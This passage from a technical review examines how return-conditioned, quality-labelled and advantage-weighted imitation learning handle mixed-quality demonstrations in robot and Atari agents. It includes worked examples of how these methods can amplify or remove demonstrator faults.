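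Doctor has to generate and score several actions at every step, and it works only if at least one of them is suitable and the estimates are accurate. Training the estimates can also give extra weight to outcomes that were better than expected. This helps to find good sequences of actions, but in a random environment it could again credit actions for lucky outcomes.

The Decision Transformer's flat line may also not hold in general. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* reports that users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, but that targets far too high or too low usually make the model perform worse.

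### Targets that the model ignores

If a model's behaviour doesn't depend on its target return, setting the target too high does no harm, but the user also can't control the model by changing the target. Someone who lowers the target to make a robot more cautious may find that it moves exactly as before.

In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured how closely several Decision Transformer variants follow their target returns. They ran each model 30 times per target, with targets ranging from random to expert returns, and calculated the root-mean-square gap between the requested and achieved scores. A gap of 0 would mean perfect control, while a model that always scored 50, whatever the target, would have a gap of about 29.

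| Model | Halfcheetah, mediocre policy | Halfcheetah, mediocre and expert policies | Walker2d, mediocre and expert policies | Average of nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 29.2 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 21.4 |
| DC | 28.9 | 17.9 | 13.6 | 17.9 |
| RADT | 25.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 18.6 |
| QT | 28.1 | 21.2 | 63.7 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 28.9 | 44.0 | 48.4 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 12.4 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

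DC and RADT change the network's architecture, and RADT does so to make the network more sensitive to the target return. QT and QCS add a learned estimate of each action's value and push the policy towards high-value actions. Q-ALIGN DT is Yang and Zhang's own model.

On the first halfcheetah dataset, most of the models did about as well as one that ignores the target. QT and QCS, by contrast, tend to earn high returns whatever the user asks for, so they follow instructions poorly. This explains their large gaps on walker2d.

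Part of the insensitivity may come from the data. If all recordings come from one policy, and small variations in its actions hardly affect the return, the ratio P(g | s, a) / P(g | s) in the reweighting formula is close to 1 for every action. A perfectly trained model would then behave almost like a plain clone at any target in the data. Russo's result is consistent with this, since conditioning changes little when the choice of action has little effect on success.

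The architecture also matters. Q-ALIGN DT has a small convolutional layer that combines neighbouring tokens before the transformer compares them. Without it, the average gap on the three datasets from mediocre policies rose from 9.2 to 14.2, but the best scores hardly changed. The network can therefore score well and still use the target poorly.

Yang and Zhang's main remedy is to penalise the policy during training when a higher target return leads it to propose an action with a lower estimated value. To check for this, they raise or lower the target slightly and compare the estimated values of the two proposed actions. They train the value estimate together with the policy, using actions the policy proposes at a raised target, so that the estimate also covers behaviour better than the average recording.

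This more than halved the Decision Transformer's average gap, from 21.4 to 9.0, and raised the total return over the nine datasets from 685 to 857. In another test, the researchers used only the target return to tell the halfcheetah robot how fast to run. Q-ALIGN DT averaged a return of −142 and the Decision Transformer −765, where values nearer zero mean the robot kept closer to the requested speed.

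However, the value estimate brings back dynamic programming and its risk of overrating untried actions. Using only which of two values is higher limits that risk, but for tasks with rare rewards, the estimate still had to be pretrained with a different method. All the tests used simulated robots. RADT followed the target return more closely on two of the nine datasets.

### Returns that reward a fault

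An agent can achieve exactly the return the user asked for and still behave badly, because the return measures only part of what the user wants. The reweighting formula predicts which faults will then survive. Let F be a faulty action, or a group of them. Adding up the formula over these actions gives

π(F | s, g) = π_dem(F | s) · P(g | s, F) / P(g | s)

If the target return is equally likely with and without the fault, the agent commits the fault as often as its demonstrators did. If the fault makes the target return more likely, the agent commits it more often than they did.

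Suppose a delivery cart earns 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise, and 42% of the recorded trips were on time. The demonstrators have three faults, each of which occurs independently on 20% of trips.

| Fault | On time when the fault occurs | Rate in the data | Rate at a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting through a crowded walkway | 90% | 20% | 43% |
| Leaving the cargo door open | 42% | 20% | 20% |
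| Taking a wrong turning | 10% | 20% | 5% |

Return conditioning removes most of the wrong turns, has no effect on the open doors, and more than doubles the trips through the crowded walkway. If engineers then record the new agent and condition on punctual trips again, the odds of taking the walkway triple each round, as long as the on-time rates with and without this shortcut don't change. The share of trips through the walkway rises from 43% to 69% after one more round and 87% after two.

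A high target return can also make a fault more common even when the fault does not help the agent reach the target. Suppose half of the trips come from skilled drivers, who are on time 80% of the time and leave the door open on 30% of trips. The other half come from novices, who are on time 20% of the time and leave it open on 10% of trips. If the agent cannot tell which kind of driver it is imitating, a target of 1 raises the rate of open doors from 20% to 26%, because most punctual trips come from the skilled drivers.

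These figures are derived rather than measured, and direct experimental evidence is thin. Pei and colleagues provide the closest test, in a simulated medical task called EpiCare. Changing the target return of a single trained policy moved it between conservative and aggressive treatment, trading clinical benefit against the risk of adverse events. This fits the derivation, although their method, Doctor, also checks estimated values as well as applying the formula. In Yang and Zhang's halfcheetah tests, the reward was forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and higher targets made the robot run faster. Neither test isolates a particular fault. A direct test would train a policy on demonstrators with one fault that raises the return and another that leaves it unchanged, then count how often the policy shows each fault as the target rises.

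Russo describes a related risk in theory. Developers often turn a return into a pass or fail by setting a threshold and imitating the recordings above it. A threshold can speed up improvement by making the differences between actions larger, but the agent then improves at passing the threshold, which may not be the real goal.

Adding a penalty for rare accidents to the reward may not correct the fault in a return-conditioned agent. Suppose that 1% of trips through the walkway injure someone, and that each injury reduces the return by 1,000 points. Cutting through now has an average return of about −9, compared with 0.3 for staying on the road. But 90% of trips through the walkway still arrive on time without hurting anyone and have a return of 1. At a target of 1, the agent therefore cuts through the crowd on 43% of trips, just as it did before the penalty. The penalty deters the agent only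 if the labels are average returns, as in ESPER, or if the agent compares the average values of its actions.

Averaging makes matters worse if the reward leaves out the danger. Cutting through the walkway then has the higher average return, 0.9, so an agent that reliably chooses the action with the higher average will cut through on every trip.

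## Generalist agents trained with quality labels

The user of a return-conditioned agent has to choose a target return, and a poor choice can make the agent take risky actions or fail. The choice is harder with a generalist agent, because a return that is excellent in one task may be poor or impossible in another. One solution is to have the model predict which returns are plausible and aim for a high one. Recent robot models instead replace the number with a coarse label, such as a quality score from 1 to 5 or a note that the demonstrator made no mistake.

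### A model that picks its own target

In 2022, Lee and colleagues trained an early example, the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, on recordings of DQN, a reinforcement-learning program, as it learned to play 41 Atari games. For each game they used two complete training runs, with 50 saved versions of the program per run and a million steps from each version. The resulting 4.1 billion steps range from the program's clumsy first attempts to its best play. Lee and colleagues kept all of them, whereas Gato's developers had kept only near-expert episodes.

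At each time step the model receives the screen, then the return from that point on, then the action and the reward. Because the return comes after the screen, the model learns to predict it. At run time, the agent first picks a target return R from an adjusted version of this prediction:

P(R | expert, h) ∝ P(R | h) · exp(κR)

Here h is the recent history, including the current screen. P(R | h) favours returns that were common in such situations, and the exponential favours high returns. The agent then predicts an action given the chosen return, and repeats the procedure at the next step.

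Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to returns of 3, 4 and 5. With κ = 1, the agent would choose these targets 40%, 39% and 21% of the time. Lee and colleagues set κ to 10. If R counts single points, each extra point then multiplies a target's weight by about 22,000, which could outweigh almost any drop in probability. A cutoff that excludes the less likely returns is therefore probably essential, and the agent used one.

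A simpler procedure, in which the agent drew 128 returns from the model's prediction and kept the highest, worked about as well. A return with a 1% chance per draw appears in 72% of batches that size, and one with a 0.01% chance appears in about 1%. Both procedures choose a new target at every step, so a bad stretch of play cannot push the target out of range. Either may still pick a return that came from luck.

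Lee and colleagues scaled each game's scores so that random play was 0% and a human player was 100%, then averaged the middle half of the games to limit the effect of a few extreme scores. The training data scored 101%, and the 200-million-parameter model scored 126%. By their count, the model beat a plain clone with the same architecture in 31 of the 41 games, though the margins vary widely.

| Game | Return-conditioned model | Plain clone |
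|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 |
| Breakout | 291 | 186 |
| Freeway | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Carnival | 2,214 | 2,987 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 |

These figures come from one training run, because the largest model took eight days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Lee and colleagues also switched off "sticky actions", a setting that makes the game repeat the player's last action at random. This made the games nearly deterministic, which is the condition under which return conditioning's guarantee holds. Both agents sampled their actions at a temperature of 1, after excluding the least likely ones. A clone that always took its most likely action might have closed part of the gap, since much of the early play in the data was probably close to random.

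The researchers also compared the agent's top three results out of 16 attempts with the best demonstration in its training data, and found large improvements in a number of games. The agent can therefore sometimes beat the best demonstration, but this comparison does not show that it typically does.

The most useful experiment on mixed-quality data used smaller models, with 40 million parameters. Lee and colleagues compared training on all the data with training on only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns in each game. The behaviour-cloned model improved when trained only on these expert episodes, but the return-conditioned model did better with all the data and outperformed the expert-trained clone. A return-conditioned model can distinguish good play from bad while still learning from the bad games what the screen looks like in unusual situations and what poor decisions lead to.

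### Labelling each action as better or worse than expected

A return covers everything that happens until the end of an episode, so it is a poor measure of any single action. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that learns from a label on each action. The label is positive or negative depending on the action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the average in the same situation.

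People first mark each recorded episode as a success or a failure. A separate value network then learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until the robot succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. Each step has a reward of −1. The advantage over the next 50 steps, or one second of robot time, is

A = (r_t + … + r_(t+49)) + V(o_(t+50)) − V(o_t)

where V is the predicted return from an observation. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 500 steps to go. If the prediction is 420 steps one second later, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 500 = 30, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50. If it fumbles and still has 480 steps to go, the advantage is −30.

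Software compares A with a threshold for the task and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. During fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they set it so that only 10% did, because training on the demonstrations had produced a policy that succeeded but was slow.

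Comparing actions with the average helps considerably because positive examples should then exist in most situations that the data cover, including bad ones. This follows from the definition of advantage, though a strict threshold can leave some situations without any. For example, a robot that has just dropped a shirt will finish late whatever it does, so recordings of this situation contain no high returns to imitate. But picking the shirt up promptly is still better than average, and earns a positive label.

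Amin and colleagues trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task. They let the robot attempt the task, labelled the new recordings and trained the model again. In some attempts, a person took over to correct a mistake. The researchers gave a positive label to every correction and to all the demonstrations in the first round of fine-tuning. Both choices assume that the person acted well, so if the person acted badly, the agent learns the fault as an example of good work.

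Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, this method more than doubled successes per hour on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement-learning methods with the same data, and both achieved far fewer successes per hour. One of them, advantage-weighted regression, keeps the imitation loss but gives less weight to actions with a low advantage. It had a reasonable success rate, but its policies were slower.

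Another of their experiments targeted a single fault. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position that often led the existing policy to fold it incorrectly, and counted only folds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The strict criterion was presumably essential. If people had marked shirts with the collar facing down as successes, the labels would not have trained the robot to stop folding them that way.

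### Speed, quality and mistakes

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence described in April 2026, trained on a much broader mixture. It included failed episodes, demonstrations with many mistakes, and attempts by earlier models, among them the recordings that π∗0.6 produced while it practised. Ai and colleagues attach three quality labels to this robot data:

- Speed is the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
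- Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives to the whole episode.
- The mistake label records whether the robot made an error, such as a missed grasp, in the current segment. People also provide this one.

During training, software omits all three labels from 15% of examples and each individual label from a further 5%. If these omissions are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three. The model therefore learns to act both with and without labels.

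At run time, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistake. The requested speed is the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, so 15% of the recorded episodes were at least that fast. All three values lie within the range of the data.

Because the model can also act without labels, engineers can exaggerate the labels' effect. This technique, classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation. In terms of probabilities, it samples approximately from

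π_w(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o, good) / π(a | o)]^w

Here π(a | o) is the policy without quality labels, and "good" stands for the labels in the run-time prompt. At w = 0 the labels have no effect, and at w = 1 the agent follows the labelled policy. As with target returns, the ratio in brackets equals P(good | o, a) / P(good | o), so a higher w favours actions that nearly always came with good labels.

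π0.7 is a flow policy, and it applies guidance at each step from noise to movement. If C is the full prompt and C₀ the prompt without quality labels, the direction of the adjustment is

∇ log π(a | o, C) + β [∇ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ log π(a | o, C₀)]

Each gradient points towards actions that the model considers more likely. The bracket contains the change that the labels make, and β sets how much more of it to add. In this form, w equals 1 + β. Ai and colleagues used β between 1.3 and 2.2, so w was between 2.3 and 3.2. In the π∗0.6 paper, β stands for w, so its β values are not directly comparable with those of Ai and colleagues.

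Suppose a robot can grasp a cup slowly, quickly or very quickly, and the very quick grasps almost always came with good labels.

| w | Slow | Quick | Very quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no labels) | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 1 (labels only) | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 62% | 28% |
| 3 | 2% | 45% | 53% |
| 5 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

At w = 5, the robot nearly always chooses a grasp that made up 2% of the data. Guidance favours whatever is most distinctive of well-labelled recordings, even if the training data contains few examples of it. A low temperature would have favoured the quick grasp, which is the most common one in those recordings. Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and make them too aggressive. They preferred to make the labels stricter during training, and when they did use guidance, they kept w between 1.5 and 2.5.

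### Adding worse demonstrations to the laundry data

Ai and colleagues tested directly whether labels let a model benefit from poor demonstrations. They ranked human recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by fold quality and speed, then made four datasets from the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the recordings. They trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with quality labels and one without.

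The model trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse, whereas larger datasets could make the model trained without labels worse. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with Atari, and this result extends it to human demonstrators and a real robot. It also fits the theory of the average demonstrator, since only the labelled model can learn from slow or careless operators without copying their pace.

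The experiment covers one task. It also changes the amount and quality of the data together, so it does not show how a labelled model would perform with an equal number of additional good recordings. Guidance may also account for part of the difference, because Ai and colleagues generally apply it to the quality labels in tasks that need dexterity, and a model without those labels cannot use it.

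Two further models were trained to test the full training mixture, one without quality labels and the other without any recordings of robots acting on their own during evaluations. π0.7 outperformed both on every task from the π∗0.6 work, most clearly in successes per hour. It also matched the specialist models that π∗0.6 had produced for each task, and exceeded their hourly output on boxes and varied laundry.

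Some of this gain comes from better demonstrators rather than better use of bad ones, because the autonomous recordings include those specialists' attempts. Ai and colleagues describe the process as distillation, in which one model learns the skills of several others. They suggest that the poorer recordings also help, by showing the model a wider range of situations. A fourth model, trained with neither labels nor autonomous recordings, would have shown whether the autonomous data helps or harms an agent trained without labels.

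### Whether the label is right and whether the robot responds to it

A label can fail because it is wrong, or because it barely changes the robot's movements. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems on two real-robot tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key on a hook. The training data for each task combined 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 in which the operator deliberately failed once or twice before recovering. Every demonstration ended in success.

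π∗0.6 labels an action by predicting the remaining time at two moments, subtracting one prediction from the other and applying a threshold. Small errors in the predictions can flip the label. The ALIGN network instead takes the images from both moments together and outputs the label directly. It trains on pairs of frames from ordinary demonstrations, so it needs no recordings of mistakes, and learns to predict whether the second frame came more than 30 frames after the first. Wang and colleagues then use it to compare frames 50 apart in the mixed data, and the action gets a positive label if the later frame appears to show progress on the task.

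On separate test recordings, these labels matched human annotations better than labels made in the style of π∗0.6 did. Their F1 scores were 87.5% against 82.5% for the bowls, and 89.9% against 88.5% for the key. F1 combines precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, with recall, the share of good frames that get a positive label.

But these scores are weak evidence that the network detects mistakes. Annotators marked as negative only about 20 frames after the start of a retry and 30 after a failure, so nearly all frames are probably positive. If 5% were negative, a network that labelled every frame positive would have an F1 of 97%. The π∗0.6-style labels marked a fixed 70% of frames as positive. This rule alone would explain their recall of 71% on the bowl task, however accurate the underlying predictions were.

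For the robot's response, Wang and colleagues compared several ways of giving the label to the model. π∗0.6 puts it in the text prompt, so it has to pass through the language part of the network before it can affect a movement. ALIGN converts the label into numbers that rescale and shift the activity in every layer of the part that generates movements. To measure the effect, the researchers held the observation and the noisy action fixed, changed only the label and recorded how the predicted movement changed. Their measure is

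separability = B / (B + W)

B is the variation between the average changes for different labels, and W is the variation among situations with the same label. A value near 0 means the label has little consistent effect. By this measure, labels in the prompt had a weaker effect than labels in every layer.

Each policy then made 30 attempts at each task.

| Training | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary demonstrations | 47% | 7% |
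| Cloning, with the retry demonstrations added | 50% | 3% |
| π∗0.6-style labels in the prompt | 50% | 27% |
| ALIGN labels in the prompt | 70% | 40% |
| ALIGN labels in every layer | 90% | 57% |

The advantage over plain cloning on the same recordings is too large to be chance. The evidence for each separate improvement is weaker. For example, the 95% intervals for the bowl task overlap, at 52–83% with the label in the prompt and 74–97% with the label in every layer. Wang and colleagues accept that their results do not show that better labels and a stronger response each help independently.

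They also trained a third robot to open a wardrobe door, this time adding a control that deleted the negative frames instead of labelling them. Plain cloning succeeded in 34% of 50 attempts. Deleting the negative frames, 5.7% of the total, raised this to 76%. ALIGN, which kept those frames with negative labels, succeeded in 86%. The last difference is only five attempts and could be chance, although ALIGN's successful attempts were also faster, averaging 43 seconds against 51. For this task, most of the benefit seems to come from no longer training the robot to imitate the few bad frames.

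Finer labels did not help. With labels in every layer, success on the key task was 57% for two labels and 33% for three. With labels in the prompt, it was 40% for two, 20% for three and 17% for four. But the extra labels only divided the same estimate of progress into smaller steps. π0.7's five-point score comes from people, who can judge things other than progress, so this result does not show that its scale is too fine.

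### Which faults get past a coarse label

None of these papers compares a coarse label with a numerical target return on the same robot data, so any explanation of why labels work better is an inference. The most likely reason is that a label has only a few values, all of which occur in training, whereas an engineer can request a return that never occurred in training. The label also stays the same throughout an episode, so bad luck cannot make it impossible to achieve.

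The training data can still contain few examples of some combinations of labels and situations. π0.7's quality score describes a whole episode, and a rater will rarely give a 5 to an episode in which the robot dropped a shirt. If the robot drops a shirt at run time, its prompt still specifies quality 5, a score that was rare for such scenes in training. The mistake label should cause less trouble because it applies to a segment, so a clean recovery after a drop can count as free of mistakes.

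Quality labels can also reward luck. In the gambling game, the demonstrators lose 2.17 on average, so a small gamble that happens to pay 1 is better than average and gets a positive label, just as the safe action does. During fine-tuning, π∗0.6 limits this problem by using the actual outcome of only the next second and an average prediction for everything after that. In pre-training, it compares the actual result of the whole episode with the prediction, so an early action can get credit for good luck much later. Human raters may recognise a lucky catch, but they may also base their score on the neat result.

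Labelling errors matter less than one might expect if annotators are right more often than wrong. Suppose a fault occurs in 20% of recorded segments. Annotators notice it in 80% of those and wrongly report it in 5% of the others. The fault then remains in 5% of the segments marked free of mistakes. The guidance formula reduces the fault further because it amplifies even an imperfect association between the fault and a bad label.

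| How labels relate to the fault | Rate in the data | Rate with the good label (w = 1) | Rate with guidance (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators usually notice it | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Labels are unrelated to it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It is more common in well-rated work | 20% | 30% | 56% |

These rates are calculated from the formula, not measured, and they assume the model has learned the labels perfectly. The last row could describe a shortcut that raters overlook, such as the delivery cart's route through the crowded walkway. π0.7 is prompted for fast episodes as well as good ones, so a risky movement that is common in fast recordings would become more frequent unless the quality or mistake label penalizes it. ALIGN has a similar weakness because its labels measure progress through the task, so a careless movement that brings the bowls closer to being stacked counts as positive.

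Faults that nearly all demonstrators share, such as rolling through stop signs, are the hardest to remove with quality labels. ALIGN learns what progress looks like from ordinary demonstrations, so a bad habit in most of them becomes part of its standard for progress. A threshold at a fixed percentile also labels some actions as positive even when every demonstrator does the task badly.

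## Filtering and reweighting mixed-quality demonstrations

Quality labels let a model train on every recording without treating them all as equally good. Engineers can also discard some poor recordings, give others less weight or use them for only part of the training. A policy trained this way needs no target return or quality label at run time.

### Cloning only the best recordings

The simplest method is filtered behaviour cloning, which trains an ordinary clone on only the highest-return trajectories or, if the task has only success and failure, on only the successful ones.

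Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) concluded in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the Decision Transformer is a much better choice than cloning or conservative Q-learning when the data are poor and the reward comes only at the end of an episode. But they trained the cloned agent in that comparison on all the recordings, good and bad. In a separate test on D4RL, they found that cloning worked best with only the top 20–40% of the data.

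Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and added a filtered clone. For D4RL, they moved each trajectory's whole return to its last step and kept the top 10% of trajectories. For robomimic, they used attempts by a reinforcement-learning program at several stages of its training. The program lifted a cube in 244 of 1,500 attempts and moved a can in 716 of 3,900, and the filtered clone trained only on those successes.

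| Method | D4RL score, average of nine datasets | Robomimic success, average of two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 38.7 | 45% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 40.8 | 30% |
| Decision Transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Filtered clone | 78.2 | 89% |
| Decision Transformer, filtered data | 72.9 | 91% |

The filtered clone beat the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets. Almost all of its lead comes from three datasets that record a program as it learns, and so mix the worst play with the best. It averaged 69.4 on these, against the Decision Transformer's 58.8. The Decision Transformer was slightly ahead on the three datasets from a single mediocre policy. Scores varied a good deal across the five training runs, so the results are weak evidence that filtering is better. They are good evidence, though, that these tasks do not need a Decision Transformer, which had twice as many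 parameters and took three times as long to train.

The two methods' similar results are unsurprising. When the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, a model conditioned on success and a filtered clone both learn how often each action occurs in the successful recordings.

This argument does not apply when rewards are given at every step. The return from the middle of an episode onward can then be high even if the episode started badly, so a return-conditioned model can learn from the good second half of a recording that a filter would discard. Omori and colleagues did not test such rewards, though they argue from earlier work that the Decision Transformer is not preferable there either. Their networks were also small and received exact positions instead of camera images, so the result is weak evidence about large generalist agents.

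A success filter has no effect on robomimic's human demonstrations, since all of them succeed. Engineers can filter by operator instead, but Bhargava and colleagues' results suggest that this helps little. Across three tasks, plain clones succeeded 80.2% of the time when trained only on the "Better" operators and 79.6% when trained on all six. The filter removed the weaker operators' habits along with two-thirds of the data.

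### How a filter selects lucky recordings

Suppose a robot loads parcels onto a truck. Placing a parcel always earns a reward of 8. Throwing it earns 10 if it lands well, which happens 30% of the time, and 0 if it breaks, so a throw earns 3 on average. The demonstrators throw 20% of the parcels. Out of 1,000 recordings, 800 show a parcel being placed, 60 show a throw that lands well, and 140 show a throw that breaks the parcel.

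| Share of recordings kept | Throws among them | Clone's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 7.0 |
| Best 50% | 12% | 7.4 |
| Best 10% | 60% | 5.0 |
| Best 5% | 100% | 3.0 |

A mild filter helps because it discards the demonstrations with broken parcels, but a strict one does harm because it keeps mostly lucky throws, which have the highest returns. Asking for the big prize in Paster and colleagues' gambling game selects for luck in the same way.

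The same problem arises when developers train language-model agents on the agents' own successful attempts, some of which reach the right answer through faulty steps. *ClawTrack* (2026) therefore describes a filter that keeps an attempt only if its outcome is correct and a grader that scores the individual steps gives it an average of at least 0.65 out of 1.

### Weighting actions by their advantage

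A filter gives each trajectory a weight of one or zero. Reweighting keeps more of the data by allowing weights in between. Nguyen and colleagues found that training on only the top 10% of trajectories gave more variable results than training on all of them with extra weight on the good ones.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, weight individual actions. Their method multiplies each term of the behaviour-cloning loss by a factor that depends on the action's advantage:

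L = −(1/N) Σ exp(Aᵢ/λ) · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

In the simplest version, the advantage Aᵢ is the return that followed the action minus V(sᵢ), a learned estimate of the average return from that state. λ controls how much more weight good actions get than bad ones. With a very large λ, all the weights are close to 1 and the result is a plain clone.

The exponential comes from an optimisation problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected advantage, subject to a limit on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrators' policy. The solution is

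π(a | s) ∝ π_dem(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/λ)

As in return conditioning, an action that no demonstrator took keeps a probability of zero.

The weights can favour lucky actions, depending on how engineers estimate the advantage. The parcel demonstrators earn 7 on average, so placing a parcel has an advantage of 1. A throw that lands well has an advantage of 10 − 7 = 3 if engineers use the return of that recording, but throwing earns only 3 on average, so its average advantage is 3 − 7 = −4.

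| λ | Throws, using each recording's own return | Throws, using the average value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | Below 0.01% |

A smaller λ makes the clone throw more parcels when the weights are based on each recording's own return, much as a stricter filter does, but makes it stop throwing when they are based on average values. The averages require a second network that estimates the value of each action, and that network's errors carry over into the weights.

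Very large weights also destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues cap them. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that applying the weights within small batches gives a biased and noisy estimate, and proposes sampling training examples in proportion to their weights instead.

Robot researchers still use the method. *AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) leaves a trained robot policy unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the random noise from which the policy generates actions. It scales the advantages so that no action can count more than about 20 times as much as another. In datasets where half the demonstrations had added noise, clean actions received about 2.3 times the weight of noisy ones. On five real-robot tasks with human demonstrations, the adjusted policy succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, and the unadjusted policy in 45.

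In simulation, Tang and colleagues also tested where the gain came from. Giving every action the same weight lowered success by 6.3 percentage points, to about the level of the unadjusted policy. Discarding the half of the actions with the lowest advantages, instead of using weights, lowered it by only 2 points. Knowing which actions were better therefore mattered much more than the choice between weighting and filtering.

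Filtering out whole episodes can discard useful data. Mei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement*, trained robot models on five simulated household tasks, with 200 expert demonstrations and 100 of a robot's own attempts for each. On average, plain cloning succeeded 31.0% of the time and filtered cloning 31.6%, but the effect of filtering varied widely between tasks. It raised success at spraying fruit trees from 0% to 14% but lowered success at cooking hot dogs from 65% to 46%, probably because the failed attempts contained useful steps.

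Mei and colleagues' method labels each stage of a task as completed or not, so a good grasp in a failed episode keeps its weight. The trained model succeeded 34.6% of the time, or 39.6% when it generated five candidate actions and chose the one it predicted would do best. The researchers apply the weights only to the action part of the loss. The part that trains the model to predict success needs the failures at full weight, because otherwise the model overestimates how likely bad actions are to succeed.

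### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

Advantage weighting improves on the demonstrators' policy once and stays close to it. Full offline reinforcement learning repeats the improvement and can stitch recordings together. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when this should be worth the trouble. They assume that an episode can earn at most 1 in total, as in tasks with a single reward for success. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove these limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy:

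Cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N

H is the length of the task, |S| the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour. It is 1 if the best policy produced the data, and 2 if some action appears in the data only half as often as the best policy would take it.

More recordings shrink every term except (C − 1)H/2, which is the performance lost by copying the demonstrators' faults. For reinforcement learning, poor data only increase the number of recordings needed, as long as the good actions appear somewhere in the data.

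When C is 1, Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on cloning's error bound of |S|H/N in the worst case. The remaining error comes from states missing from the data, where neither method has a basis for choosing an action. Since N counts single steps, N/H is roughly the number of episodes, so this limit agrees with Foster and colleagues' finding that a clone's error need not grow with the length of the task.

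Even with near-expert data, reinforcement learning can do better than behaviour cloning if only a few states are critical. A state is non-critical if many actions are almost as good as the best one. For example, a cart crossing an open hall towards a narrow doorway can take many headings in the hall, but must steer precisely at the door. In the hall, rewards are enough to identify a good heading, whereas a clone has to reproduce the demonstrator's mixture of headings, including an occasional bad one. At the doorway, the two methods do equally well.

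Kumar and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning has a better performance guarantee than behaviour cloning when an episode contains about one critical state on average. The proof covers one algorithm and requires plenty of data on every action in every state. The advantage disappears when every step is critical, as in driving along a cliff edge.

Surprisingly, reinforcement learning on noisy demonstrations can handle long tasks better than cloning an expert. If the recordings cover the states that the best policy often visits, reinforcement learning's error grows with √H, where H is the length of the task, while the error of a clone trained on an equal amount of expert data grows with H. Making the task four times as long then doubles the first error and quadruples the second. The noisy recordings help because they include mistakes and what happened next.

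They tested this on simulated robot tasks, with conservative Q-learning as the reinforcement-learning method and scripted programs as the demonstrators.

| Task | Clone, expert data | Q-learning, expert data, untuned | Q-learning, expert data, tuned | Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
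| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The gain from noisy data is large, but the third column shows that it depends heavily on tuning. Without tuning, Q-learning was no better than cloning overall. Bhargava and colleagues found that the same algorithm succeeded only 26.5% of the time on robomimic's human demonstrations, compared with 79.6% for cloning. They suggest that this is because a single reward at the end has to pass back through too many steps of the value estimate. Practical algorithms can fall far short of what the theory shows a well-behaved one could achieve.

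The coverage condition also means that the method can correct random slips, but not an error that every demonstrator makes in the same state.

### Measuring a demonstration's effect on the policy

Returns cannot separate good demonstrations from bad ones when every demonstration succeeds. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy. They train a policy on all the data, test it, and trace its successes and failures back to the demonstrations that caused them.

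Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would answer the question directly, but at great cost. An influence function approximates the answer from a single trained network. It compares the direction in which a demonstration pushes the network's parameters with the direction that would make a particular action more likely, and corrects for the curvature of the loss. CUPID adds up these effects over each test run:

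Score(ξ) = average over test runs τ of R(τ) · I(ξ, τ)

I(ξ, τ) estimates how much more likely the actions in run τ would become if demonstration ξ had slightly more weight in training. R(τ) is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed.

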